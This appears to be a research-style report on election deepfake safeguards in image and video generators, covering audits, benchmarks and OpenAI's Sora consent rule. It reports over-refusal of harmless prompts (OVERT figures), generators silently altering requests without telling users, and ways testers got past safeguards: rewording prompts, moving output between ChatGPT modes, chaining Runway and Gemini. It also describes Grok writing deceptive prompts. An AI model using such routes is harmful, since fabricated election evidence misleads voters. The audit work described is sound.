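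For *OVERT* (2025), outside researchers Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested several other companies' generators and described their safeguards. Google's Imagen 3 had filters on both text and pictures, much like OpenAI's design. FLUX1.1 Pro, from the German company Black Forest Labs, checked finished pictures for sexual or violent material. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open-weight model, had no built-in screening, so the researchers attached a separate checker that compares each picture with a fixed list of unsafe concepts, using cosine similarity, as face matching does. The list mostly covers sexual content and includes nothing resembling a politician on a stage, so a fake endorsement would pass. *OVERT* reports results by category but, unlike OpenAI's September card, has no category for politics.

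### Outcomes between yes and no

Besides drawing the rally picture or refusing, a generator can change a detail without telling the user, returning Whitlock waving alone or beside nobody in particular. Thinking mode in Images 2.0 does something similar when it converts a harmful request into a safe one, and OpenAI's card doesn't mention notifying the user. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), a January comparison of seven AI models, included two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. It reports that Nano Banana Pro silently altered risky requests, while Seedream either blocked them or let the harmful content through.

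Changing a request without telling the user spares them a lecture and gives a fraudster no clear sign of where the limit is, but it is worse for honest users. The editor who asks for Whitlock in front of flooded houses and gets her in front of dry ones may blame the model's drawing ability, try six more times and never learn that a safety rule caused the change.

Adding a visible mark is more transparent. The generator draws the requested ballot and prints "SAMPLE" across it, so a teacher can still use it in class and a casual viewer won't mistake it for a real one. Marks work better on documents than on pictures of people. Viewers would learn little from a mark on a photorealistic image of Whitlock, and anyone could crop it out.

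OpenAI's compromise for the midterms was stylization, which returns a cartoon or illustration when the user asks for a photorealistic image. Since its update of 20 October 2026, OpenAI has applied it to requests for images that depict election interference or may discourage voting. Stylization depends on the scene, regardless of who appears in it, so a request for masked strangers emptying a ballot box produces a cartoon, as does a request for Whitlock emptying one. The measure doesn't cover a request for Whitlock raising a candidate's hand, because a fake endorsement neither interferes with the voting nor discourages it. Only the general rules and checks apply to that request.

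OpenAI reasons that a viewer is less likely to mistake a cartoon for documentary evidence, and that the approach leaves room for illustration and social commentary. This is sensible, within limits, because pictures of ballot fraud do harm by seeming to prove that something happened, and a drawing doesn't look like proof. A political cartoonist loses little, and a columnist who wants to illustrate voter intimidation still gets a usable image. A county clerk who wants realistic pictures to train poll workers loses something, though far less than if the request were refused.

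A cartoon can still mislead in other ways. A cheerful drawing of a ballot box with the wrong election date is as effective as a photograph, perhaps more so, because people share it more readily. OpenAI says its bans on election interference and on discouraging people from voting also apply to cartoons, so a stylized image must still pass the other checks.

The measure also depends on recognizing the scene. A request for a picture of a long line outside a school gives no hint of an election, but the picture discourages voting once somebody posts it with the caption "Four-hour wait, don't bother". OpenAI announced the measure only two weeks before the vote, and the announcement includes no test of how often it catches the scenes it should or turns harmless ones into cartoons.

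### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

Even a very accurate filter can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 2% of 10,000 requests naming politicians are deceptive, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. It would block 190 deceptive requests and 490 harmless ones.

| | Deceptive | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
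| Requests | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Blocked | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Drawn | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |

Of the 680 requests that the filter blocks, 490 are harmless, or 72%. The reason is that harmless requests outnumber deceptive ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group produces more blocks than a high success rate on the small one. If p is the share of requests that are deceptive, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly blocks, then

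harmless share of blocks = (1 − p) × f / [(1 − p) × f + p × c]

With the numbers above, this is 0.049 / (0.049 + 0.019), which again gives 72%.

Catching more deceptive requests hardly helps, since 71% of blocked requests would be harmless even if the filter caught all 200. Cutting the share of harmless requests it blocks from 5% to 1% would bring that figure down to 34%. The mix of requests matters just as much. If a fifth of them were deceptive, as might happen on a service popular with fraudsters, only 17% of the requests the original filter blocked would be harmless.

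Each extra check turns away more honest users for every additional fake it prevents. Suppose the company adds a second check that stops half of the ten deceptive requests still getting through and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. It prevents five more fakes and turns away another 186 honest users, about 37 for each fake. The March 2025 figures for the chat model's refusals show the same pattern in a real system, though OpenAI ran that test on difficult requests rather than ordinary traffic.

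Such a filter may still be justified. A pupil who can't generate a portrait of Whitlock can download a photograph of her, whereas a convincing fake may reach a million voters. A company could reasonably accept annoying 490 users to stop 190 fakes. It might decide differently if the 490 were mostly satirists and news editors, whose claims deserve more weight. Stylization makes the decision easier, because a user flagged by mistake gets a cartoon instead of nothing.

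To weigh these drawbacks, outsiders would need all three quantities in the formula. OpenAI's 2026 cards for versions 2.0 and 2.5 give something like c for adversarial prompts. They don't give f, because they include no harmless prompts. They don't give p either, as OpenAI stresses that the results don't show how often such adversarial prompts arise in practice. OpenAI reported in November that people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. At that volume, even a filter that wrongly blocked only one request in a thousand would turn away about 4 million a week.

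### What OVERT found

Cheng and colleagues built the OVERT benchmark to try to measure the missing quantity, f, from outside. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts that sound harmful, in nine categories such as violence, privacy and illegal activities. The team used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to write most of the prompts by adapting an existing collection of text questions, and then to discard any that were actually harmful. People checked a sample of 100 prompts per category and agreed with more than 92% of the harmless labels. For comparison, the team also wrote harmful versions of 1,785 prompts from a smaller set of 1,800.

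They tested four models in 2025. They tested one of them, DALL·E 3, through both ChatGPT's website and the API that software developers use.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% |

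All of these systems are now old, and the percentages don't measure how Images 2.5 or Nano Banana Pro behave. Across systems and categories, safer behavior on harmful prompts went with more refusals of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. But DALL·E 3 through the API refused more harmful prompts than Imagen 3 and fewer harmless ones, so better screening can improve both at once.

The gap between the two routes to DALL·E 3 is striking because both used the same image model. The researchers guessed that OpenAI had set stricter filters for the general public. The chat model's refusals may also have contributed, as they did in OpenAI's later test of GPT-4o.

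Some filters seemed to react to words regardless of context. DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT refused 88% of the harmless prompts about individuals' privacy and 93% of the harmful ones. For prompts about illegal activities, it refused more of the harmless ones (74%) than the harmful ones (67%). One harmless prompt it refused asked for a video game scene about smuggling.

To select difficult prompts, OVERT ran each candidate eight times through Chameleon, a model from Meta, and kept those that Chameleon refused often enough. Everyday users would therefore meet far fewer refusals than the table suggests. OVERT also has no category for pictures of public figures. Its privacy prompts concern personal information, such as James Bond's driving record, so the benchmark can't show how often a generator refuses an ordinary portrait of a governor.

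Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal only when the system returned no picture or a completely masked one, so partial compliance, such as a cartoon or a quietly altered scene, would count as acceptance. They also tested whether having Gemini reword the harmless prompts first would avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut Imagen 3's refusal rate from 48% to 2%. But only 44% of the reworded prompts kept their original meaning, so users would often have received pictures they had not asked for.

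*A Safety Report* is more recent, but it concentrates on harmful requests. It found that Nano Banana Pro complied with rules drawn from regulations in 65.59% of cases and Seedream 4.5 in 57.53%. Both reliably suppressed nudity but did poorly on more abstract violations, including copyright infringement and what the researchers call "political subversion", because they had difficulty inferring the intent or legal context of a request. The Whitlock rally picture is difficult for the same reason, since everything visible in it is permissible and only the claim that she supports the candidate is false.

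## What tests of image generators found

OpenAI wrote the prompts for its own safety tests. Since 2024, journalists, campaign groups and outside researchers have run audits by sending a generator a set of requests and counting what it produces. Auditors can't see the filters, so they usually have to guess why a request failed or succeeded. They also count different things, so a generator can do well on one measure and badly on another.

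### Tests around the 2024 elections

In March 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a test of four popular tools: Midjourney, Stability AI's DreamStudio, Microsoft's Image Creator and ChatGPT Plus (the paid version, which used DALL·E 3). Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half asked for Joe Biden or Donald Trump in a compromising situation, such as a hospital bed or a jail cell. The other half asked for apparent evidence of election fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster. The researchers tried every prompt on every tool, for a total of 160 test runs.

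In each run, the researchers entered the plain prompt in the first round and reworded it in the second to get past the tool's safeguards. Three of them judged the results. A run counted as a failure if either round produced a picture that matched the basic intention of the prompt and that at least two judges found realistic and potentially misleading. The tools failed in 41% of runs.

| Tool, March 2024 | Candidate prompts (20) | Voting prompts (20) | All prompts (40) |
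|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Image Creator | 0% | 75% | 38% |
| DreamStudio | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| ChatGPT Plus | 0% | 55% | 28% |
| All four | 24% | 59% | 41% |

(The 30% and the 24% follow from CCDH's other figures.)

ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every misleading picture of a candidate but produced most of the voting scenes. Software can spot a famous name or face fairly easily. It has more trouble with an image of a dumpster full of paper, which is misleading about an election only when someone claims the paper is real ballots. CCDH noted that many of the voting scenes, including implausibly long lines at polling places, didn't appear to break the companies' policies.

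ChatGPT Plus and DreamStudio had the fewest failures, for different reasons. ChatGPT Plus produced no realistic pictures from plain prompts, and all eleven of its failures came after testers reworded the prompts. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but many of its pictures contained errors that made them unconvincing, so it would have failed more often with a better image model and the same screening.

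Stability AI responded to the findings by saying that it had updated its policies on 1 March to prohibit creating disinformation and was still implementing the change, according to CNN's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election-related images, study finds*.

CCDH also searched Midjourney's server, where most users' pictures are visible to other paying subscribers. It found realistic pictures of Trump's arrest and of Biden giving money to Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Ordinary users were already making the kind of picture the auditors had asked for, though some may have meant it as a joke.

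After Midjourney promised to block pictures of Biden and Trump, the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested it again. Midjourney still produced misleading pictures of one or the other in 50% of tests, sometimes after only a trivial change to the prompt. The rate in March had been 65%.

Grok got an image generator later that year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 20 prompts based on false claims about major news and gave them to three generators. Grok produced pictures that could support the claim in 16 cases, Midjourney in 9 and DALL·E in 2. That August, Michigan Public (2024) reported that Grok had drawn someone stuffing a ballot drop box, while ChatGPT Plus had refused the same prompt on the grounds that the picture could seem to promote election fraud.

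The German research group AlgorithmWatch instead asked only for harmless pictures. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes how the group wrote four neutral prompts, such as the candidate giving a speech to a crowd, and entered them in English and German for each candidate of Germany's main democratic parties in the 2024 European election. Between mid-March and mid-April, the group collected 8,700 images from DALL·E 3, Stable Diffusion XL 1.0 and Midjourney 6.

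Only 40 requests failed, nearly all of them in German, and the tools gave no reason. OpenAI had announced in January that DALL·E would decline requests for images of real people, including candidates. Even if all 40 failures were refusals by DALL·E, it declined fewer than 2% of the requests it received.

The pictures rarely looked like the candidates, probably because most of these politicians were too obscure for the models to have learned their faces. DALL·E also rewrote prompts before generating images, changing a request for the politician Hannah Neumann to one for "a blonde female politician". Programmers using the API could see the rewritten prompt, but people using the normal interface could not. Some tools took names literally, so prompts about Alexandra Geese, a member of the European Parliament, sometimes produced pictures of geese. Midjourney refused any prompt containing "Trump",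 although many other people have that name.

DALL·E's safeguard therefore appears fairly effective at preventing likenesses, even though it led to few or no refusals. Candidates who saw the pictures were relieved that the tools had not produced realistic fakes of them. Carola Rackete, lead candidate of the party Die Linke, still objected, saying that generators should not depict anyone without consent, however poor the result. Midjourney and OpenAI did not answer AlgorithmWatch's questions, and an adviser to Stability AI said only that the company had introduced "a number of mitigations".

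Obscurity protects politicians less now that several generators accept uploaded photos.

### Which public figures the generators would draw

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism ran a simpler test in October 2025. The researchers asked six image and video generators to show each of fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest, and recorded which of them each generator would depict. CJR published the test in its article on Andrew Cuomo's AI advertisement.

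Grok depicted all fifteen public figures, and Meta AI depicted all of them except Taylor Swift. ChatGPT, which then used the GPT-4o image generator, depicted about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Gemini had been among the most restrictive generators until Google's release that month.

ChatGPT's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published rule. Since March 2025 the company had allowed pictures of adult public figures who had not opted out, and a protest is a lawful, ordinary scene. Either about half of these people had opted out, or the filters were blocking pictures that the rule allowed. The test can't show which, because users see the same refusal either way.

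The Tow Center's test measured how permissive the generators were, and a high score isn't necessarily bad. A picture of a mayoral candidate at a protest might illustrate a news article or a joke, and people who care most about political speech might prefer Grok's result to ChatGPT's.

The video part of the test covered Sora, OpenAI's new app, which was the most restrictive generator tested. It made a video of a real person only if that person had created a "cameo", a likeness for others to use, and the user had tagged it. OpenAI explained the stricter treatment by quoting its own statement that "hyperrealistic video and audio" raises concerns about likeness, misuse and deception. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, still made deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release, using more sophisticated methods than the Tow Center's.

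The Tow Center counted a picture as allowed even when it didn't look like the person. It counted both Grok and Meta AI as allowing pictures of Zohran Mamdani, though neither could draw him accurately. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* by counting refusals and recognizable likenesses separately. They tested fourteen image models in March 2026. They work for Sony, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it owns film and music rights.

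The prompts about real people covered 46 celebrities, including Julia Roberts, Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and the Korean actor Park Bo-gum. The researchers did not set out to cover politicians. Of the nine prompts for each celebrity, three gave the name and six only described the person's appearance. They identified refusals from the providers' error codes and used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to judge whether each image showed anyone recognizable.

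The fourteen models refused celebrity prompts less often than prompts about most kinds of fictional character, but they produced recognizable celebrities less often than any kind of character. As an example, the researchers cited 56 prompts about the actor Daniel Craig, four for each model. The models refused 7 and produced a recognizable Craig for 19. The other 30 prompts produced pictures of someone else or of nobody in particular. Half of the 56 prompts left out Craig's name, which probably explains much of the low recognition rate, because a thirty-word description of a face fits thousands of men and he has no identifying costume to describe, as Wonder Woman does.

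Models differed widely in how often they refused prompts that named a celebrity. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused nearly all of them, while the three open-weight models, which the researchers ran on their own computers, refused none. The high refusal rates show that a company can block names if it wants to.

The likeness figures are rough. In a separate trial on 14,809 labeled images of people, characters and logos, the vision-language model was right 67.7% of the time and tended to report famous subjects that were not there. Nobody checked its judgments on the generated images themselves. The researchers reached the commercial models through APIs, where the safeguards can differ from those in a consumer app. OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 only a month later.

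### The Brennan Center's tests before the midterms

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, ran the largest audit of 2026 to focus on the US midterms. It published *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* in August, after six months of testing. One of the testers described the work in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Lawrence Norden, another of the study's seven authors, explained its design in an interview with Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026).

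The researchers first tested text responses. Posing as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories, they presented six chatbots with false claims about voting machines, mail ballots and noncitizen voters. All six disputed every claim, even under repeated questioning, but half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation.

The researchers then used the same false claims as the basis for fake evidence. All the chatbots gave advice on making such material convincing. When the researchers asked for 100 prompts that would work in any generator, most chatbots declined. Grok wrote them, with a warning that some could lead to civil unrest but also a note that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. In later runs, it wrote the prompts without the note. SpaceXSI's published policy also has no election clause.

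The researchers used these prompts to request images, video and audio, and every tool they tested produced convincing fakes. The images included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Norden said that each tool produced "at least a decent number" of deceptive items. The chatbots mostly failed to identify such fakes afterwards.

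Some tools made the fakes more persuasive than the researchers had asked for by adding government seals and, in some pictures, real officials not named in the prompt. A check of the prompt would miss these officials, so protecting them requires checking the finished picture.

ChatGPT's behavior depended on the mode. Its slower "thinking" mode refused to make a fake Department of Homeland Security memo. It instead offered a version marked as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", and would not remove the mark when the researchers asked. The faster "instant" mode removed the mark and restored the real department's name in seconds, so users could get around the slower mode's refusal by taking its output to the faster one.

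When asked for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway tried to make the request harmless by drawing ordinary letters instead, without telling the user. The researchers then gave the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots. Each company's system processed only its own part of the job, so Gemini had no information about what Runway had declined to draw.

The researchers contacted all the major AI companies on the day the study came out. A week later, Norden said that every company that had responded was willing to talk, and that none had consulted the center before then.

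In October the center repeated the image tests on the same six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) concluded in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only OpenAI had made real safety improvements. The table combines Ahmed's account with EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sometimes made realistic fakes; fast mode removed a mark that slow mode had insisted on | Cartoons in response to election-fraud prompts; for the memo, a cartoon in fast mode and a refusal in slow mode |
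| Gemini | Made fakes with a visible watermark | More realistic fakes, with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made the order, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made convincing fakes | Little change |

The evidence for these changes varies in strength. The watermark is missing from every Gemini picture, so chance can't explain it. ChatGPT's cartoons appeared consistently and match the stylization that OpenAI announced on 20 October. Ahmed's evidence of a change at Meta AI comes from a single prompt, which the generator refused in April and answered with a picture in October. Generators can respond differently to the same words on different days, so this is weak evidence that Meta relaxed its safeguards.

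Most of the Brennan Center's prompts concerned ballots, documents and anonymous people. The results show that six widely used generators would fabricate evidence of election fraud, but not whether a generator recognizes a politician's face, respects an opt-out or stops a fake endorsement. A generator's results on voting scenes can differ widely from its results on candidates. In CCDH's 2024 tests, Image Creator failed on 75% of the prompts for voting scenes and on none of those for candidates.

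NewsGuard found the opposite imbalance in a 2026 test of fakes about named candidates. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), online by 28 October, reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced pictures spreading false and disparaging claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. At about the same time, the Brennan Center was praising ChatGPT's progress. Both findings can be correct, because stylization covers scenes of election interference but not made-up scandals about candidates. Even if NewsGuard ran its test before the October update, the update probably wouldn't have changed the result much.

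NewsGuard's 80% is also far from OpenAI's own figures. In the September system card for Images 2.5, at most about 1% of political test prompts produced a bad picture that reached the user, and the system counted about 90% of the results as harmless. NewsGuard started from claims it knew to be false, while OpenAI's automated grader may not have known which claims were false. The gap gives some reason to doubt the 90% figure, but it doesn't prove that the grader missed deceptive pictures, because the two tests used different prompts.

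### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The tests used different requests and counted different outcomes, so Midjourney's 65% and OpenAI's 80% do not show that Midjourney is safer.

| Test | What it asked for | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| CCDH, March 2024 | Damaging pictures of two candidates; evidence of fraud or intimidation | Realistic, misleading pictures, after up to two rounds |
| AlgorithmWatch, spring 2024 | Harmless scenes with German candidates | Refusals |
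| NewsGuard, 2024 | Pictures supporting false news claims | Pictures that could support the claim |
| Tow Center, October 2025 | Public figures at a protest | People the generator would depict |
| Hoag and colleagues, March 2026 | Celebrities, named or only described | Refusals and recognizable likenesses |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Fake evidence about elections | Convincing fakes |

Testers can score the same image differently. Suppose someone asks a generator for a picture of Dana Whitlock, the invented governor, at a protest, and it returns a photorealistic image of a woman who looks nothing like her. The Tow Center would count this as allowed, as it did with Mamdani. Hoag and colleagues would record neither a refusal nor a likeness. CCDH would probably call it safe, because the image doesn't match the intention of the prompt.

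The mix of prompts can change a ranking even within one audit. CCDH used 20 prompts about candidates and 20 about voting. If each tool's failure rate on each type had stayed the same but the mix had been different, the totals would have been these:

| Mix of 40 prompts | ChatGPT Plus | Image Creator | DreamStudio | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 candidate, 10 voting | 14% | 19% | 33% | 65% |
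| 20 candidate, 20 voting (actual) | 28% | 38% | 35% | 65% |
| 10 candidate, 30 voting | 41% | 56% | 38% | 65% |

DreamStudio ranks third in the first row and best in the last only because the mix changed. Neither mix is the correct one. Someone worried about candidates' reputations would give more weight to the first column of CCDH's results, and an election official would give more to the second.

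Failure rates also depend on how many pictures a tool returns per prompt. Some tools in CCDH's test returned several, and one misleading picture was enough for a failure. If each picture independently has a 20% chance of being misleading, a tool that returns one picture fails 20% of the time, while a tool that returns four fails about 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). This scoring method is reasonable because a determined forger can also keep trying, but the result can't be compared with a rate per picture.

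Small samples add more uncertainty. CJR reported that ChatGPT allowed "about half" of the Tow Center's fifteen figures, which might mean 7 of 15, or 47%. To estimate how far such a figure could be from the rate for public figures in general, statisticians use a confidence interval. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.467 and n = 15, this becomes (0.595 ± 0.283) / 1.256, or about 25% to 70%. The true rate could plausibly be a quarter or more than two thirds.

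By the same formula, Grok's 15 of 15 gives a range of about 80% to 100%, and Meta AI's 14 of 15 gives about 70% to 99%. Grok was therefore probably more permissive than ChatGPT, but the test doesn't show whether it was more permissive than Meta AI. Midjourney's apparent improvement in 2024 is also uncertain, because its 13 failures in 20 candidate prompts in March give a range of 43% to 82%, which includes the 50% that CCDH found later.

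The formula for these ranges requires cases drawn at random from a larger group, but the auditors chose prompts and people they found interesting. Generators may treat fifteen world-famous celebrities differently from fifteen state legislators, so an interval calculated from the first group can't be used to estimate results for the second.

A test result may also apply only to the mode, access method and date tested. The Brennan Center got opposite results from two modes of ChatGPT in the same round of tests. In the earlier OVERT tests, DALL·E 3 behaved differently on ChatGPT's website than through its API. Gemini's treatment of public figures changed within weeks in autumn 2025. OpenAI released Images 2.6 the day after the midterms, so even the October 2026 results for ChatGPT may no longer apply.

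None of the audits measures how often people make such requests or how many fakes reach voters. OpenAI has published one relevant figure, cited by Greene et al. (2025). It rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates on the two major parties' tickets in the month before the 2024 election. Demand was clearly high, but OpenAI was then refusing pictures of politicians regardless of purpose, so the total includes an unknown number of requests for school projects and jokes along with any attempts at deception.

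Comparisons over time are more reliable when the same people give the same prompts to the same product and score the results in the same way, as the Brennan Center did in spring and October. But its rerun can't show whether OpenAI's improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests. CCDH, NewsGuard and the Brennan Center asked only for pictures that a company would want to stop, so a generator that refused every request would get a perfect score from all three. To detect excessive refusals, an auditor would have to send both harmless and harmful requests about the same politicians, such as Whitlock's portrait for the school project and a picture of Whitlock taking a bribe. AlgorithmWatch and the Tow Center used harmless or ambiguous requests but no clearly deceptive ones to compare them with.

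## Video generators and consent to use a likeness

A consent rule depends on whether the person shown agreed to appear. This is a more factual question than what the user intends, which filters for deception have to guess. OpenAI applied a consent rule to living people in Sora 2, the video model it released on 30 September 2025. For still images, the company already let users depict adult public figures who had not opted out. It was more cautious with Sora because the model could produce highly realistic video with matching sound.

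### How a cameo worked

OpenAI offered Sora 2 through an invitation-only app. People who joined recorded themselves, first from several angles and then while speaking, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. The app turned this into a "cameo", a reusable likeness of the person's face and voice. Each person chose who could use their cameo in videos: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone.

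If Dana Whitlock, the invented governor, had opened her cameo only to her press office, her staff could have used it to make a video of her stacking sandbags, but her rival's staff could not have used it to show her asleep at her desk. OpenAI also tried to block other ways of using her likeness. At launch, it did not let users generate public figures from text, upload videos or turn one video into another, and it restricted uploads of photos showing a realistic person.

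Cameo videos still had to pass safety checks. Classifiers screened the prompt, and other software scanned the finished video's frames, a written description of the scene and a transcript of the sound. When a real person appeared, extra classifiers looked for non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud. The transcript should help with fake endorsements, since people in videos usually say aloud whom they support, while a still picture of two politicians on a stage leaves the viewer to infer it. But a video of Whitlock praising a candidate is a real endorsement if her office writes the script and a fake one if a stranger with access to her cameo writes the same words. OpenAI conceded that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

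Agreeing to a cameo is also different from approving a particular video. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul let the public use his cameo, and users soon made videos of him being confronted by police over an invented hit-and-run. Paul treated the videos as publicity. Rosenberg, in *Forgiveness Before Permission*, puts their views at more than a billion in six days and notes that Paul was an investor in OpenAI. A politician who made the same choice would let strangers decide what she appears to say, and only the filters would limit them.

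### What the system card measured

To test the safety stack, OpenAI gathered thousands of adversarial prompts and ran them through a version of the model built to comply with every request. It graded the resulting videos, then measured the share of unsafe videos that the output checks blocked and the share of harmless ones they let through. The error rates in the table are 100% minus each share.

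| Category, September 2025 | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Adult sexual content, no real person's likeness | 3.96% | 3.80% |
| Adult sexual content, with a likeness | 1.60% | 2.40% |
| Self-harm | 0.30% | 5.40% |
| Violence and gore | 4.90% | 3.00% |
| Political persuasion that breaks policy | 4.48% | 1.33% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.18% | 0.89% |

The right-hand column makes it possible to estimate roughly what share of blocked videos would be harmless. OpenAI's 2026 cards for its image models have no equivalent. If 200 of 10,000 political videos broke the rules, then at the rates in the table the checks would block 191 of those and about 130 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so roughly 40% of the blocked videos would be harmless. The 2% share of rule-breaking videos is invented, and the harmless videos in OpenAI's test may have been harder to judge than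 ordinary ones.

The table has no row for the consent rule, OpenAI's most distinctive safeguard. The second row measures whether the checks caught sexual content that used somebody's likeness, not whether they caught non-sexual videos of an actor who had never registered. OpenAI had outside testers probe likeness use before the launch but published no figures on it, so there is no public measure of how often the rule worked.

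A consent rule also doesn't stop fabricated news about people who don't exist, such as a made-up election official destroying ballots, because there is nobody whose permission is needed. In October 2025, NewsGuard asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims that had circulated as news, and Sora produced them for 16.

### Bryan Cranston and Martin Luther King Jr.

Within weeks, Sora had depicted public figures who had not consented. They included living actors, whom the consent rule should have protected, and dead public figures, whom OpenAI allowed users to depict.

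The actor Bryan Cranston alerted SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, after his likeness appeared in Sora videos without his permission, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent*. Sora's system card mentions blocklists but doesn't explain how the software recognized people who had no cameo. Faces are harder to block than names because the software has no recording of people who never registered, so it needs another way to tell that a generated man is Cranston. It could do this for a list of famous actors, but probably not for every county commissioner whose face the model has learned.

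Two large talent agencies did not trust the system to protect their clients. Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency opted their clients out of Sora, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, although OpenAI's published rule already excluded living people who had not opted in. United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation".

In a joint statement with the union and the agencies in the second half of October, OpenAI announced an opt-in policy under which all artists, performers and individuals could decide whether and how Sora simulated them. It also promised to remove existing material that broke the policy. For living people, the policy largely repeated the rule in the September card, so the actors mainly gained a public promise to enforce it. All of the parties also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress on digital replicas.

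The card's ban on generating public figures from text had no stated exception for the dead, but users could make videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Others showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store or fleeing the police. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her videos of her father.

On 16 October 2025, after King's estate complained, OpenAI and the estate jointly announced that Sora would stop depicting him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in showing historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how a likeness is used. Representatives of other dead people could ask for the same. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that OpenAI had not made clear how it would tell a public figure from a historical one, or whether each family would have to apply separately. King's daughter Bernice wrote that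 many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech" and were "foolishness".

OpenAI's argument has some merit. A history teacher may want to use a video of Kennedy in a lesson about the space race, and Kennedy can't give consent. The argument is weaker for a realistic video of King shoplifting, which teaches nothing about King and repeats a racial stereotype. Videos of dead people can also deceive viewers. One Sora video altered King's "I Have a Dream" speech, and viewers could mistake such a clip for archive footage more easily than they could a clip of King rapping.

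OpenAI closed the Sora website and app on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model. The company planned to delete users' data after any final export period. Deletion doesn't affect videos that people had already downloaded and reposted, so someone who consented in October 2025 can only partly withdraw that consent.

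### The video services still running

Of the large services that remain, Meta AI has the closest equivalent to Sora's cameos. Its opt-in likeness feature covers video as well as images, but it has the same gap when users type a famous person's name.

Google's Veo and SpaceXSI's Grok Imagine have no consent system of this kind for public figures. Both companies rely instead on their general bans on deceptive impersonation. A video of Whitlock endorsing a stranger breaks those rules, but a filter may not stop it. SpaceXSI's best-documented technical block applies only to revealing clothing.

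Runway, an American company that specializes in video, appears to rely more on blocking names. In the March 2026 test by Sony's researchers, Runway's Gen-4 Image model refused nearly every prompt that named a celebrity. That model makes still pictures, so the result may not apply to Runway's video models. The Tow Center found that OpenAI set different limits for Sora, its video generator, than for ChatGPT.

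Kling and Seedance come from the Chinese companies Kuaishou and ByteDance. Chinese rules in force since January 2023 require services that edit faces or voices to tell users to obtain separate consent from the person concerned. This makes the user responsible for asking, and the notice doesn't verify that they did. In February 2026, a widely shared clip made with Seedance 2.0 showed Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. After protests from Hollywood, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against unauthorized use of likenesses.

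These cases are weak evidence of how the services compare today. A viral clip proves that a safeguard failed once, but not how many similar requests it blocked. The tests of Meta AI, Grok and Runway described here counted still images, and Sora, which NewsGuard tested for video, has closed.

### Who has to act

An opt-out list and an opt-in rule differ only in how they treat people who have not made a choice or cannot make one. After October 2025, Sora required opt-in consent for depicting living people and used something close to an opt-out list for the dead.

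| Person requested | Opt-out list | Opt-in consent | Sora after October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitlock, who has never heard of the service | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Whitlock, who has agreed to let anyone use her likeness | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A dead governor whose estate objects | Blocked, if estates can apply | Blocked | Blocked on request |
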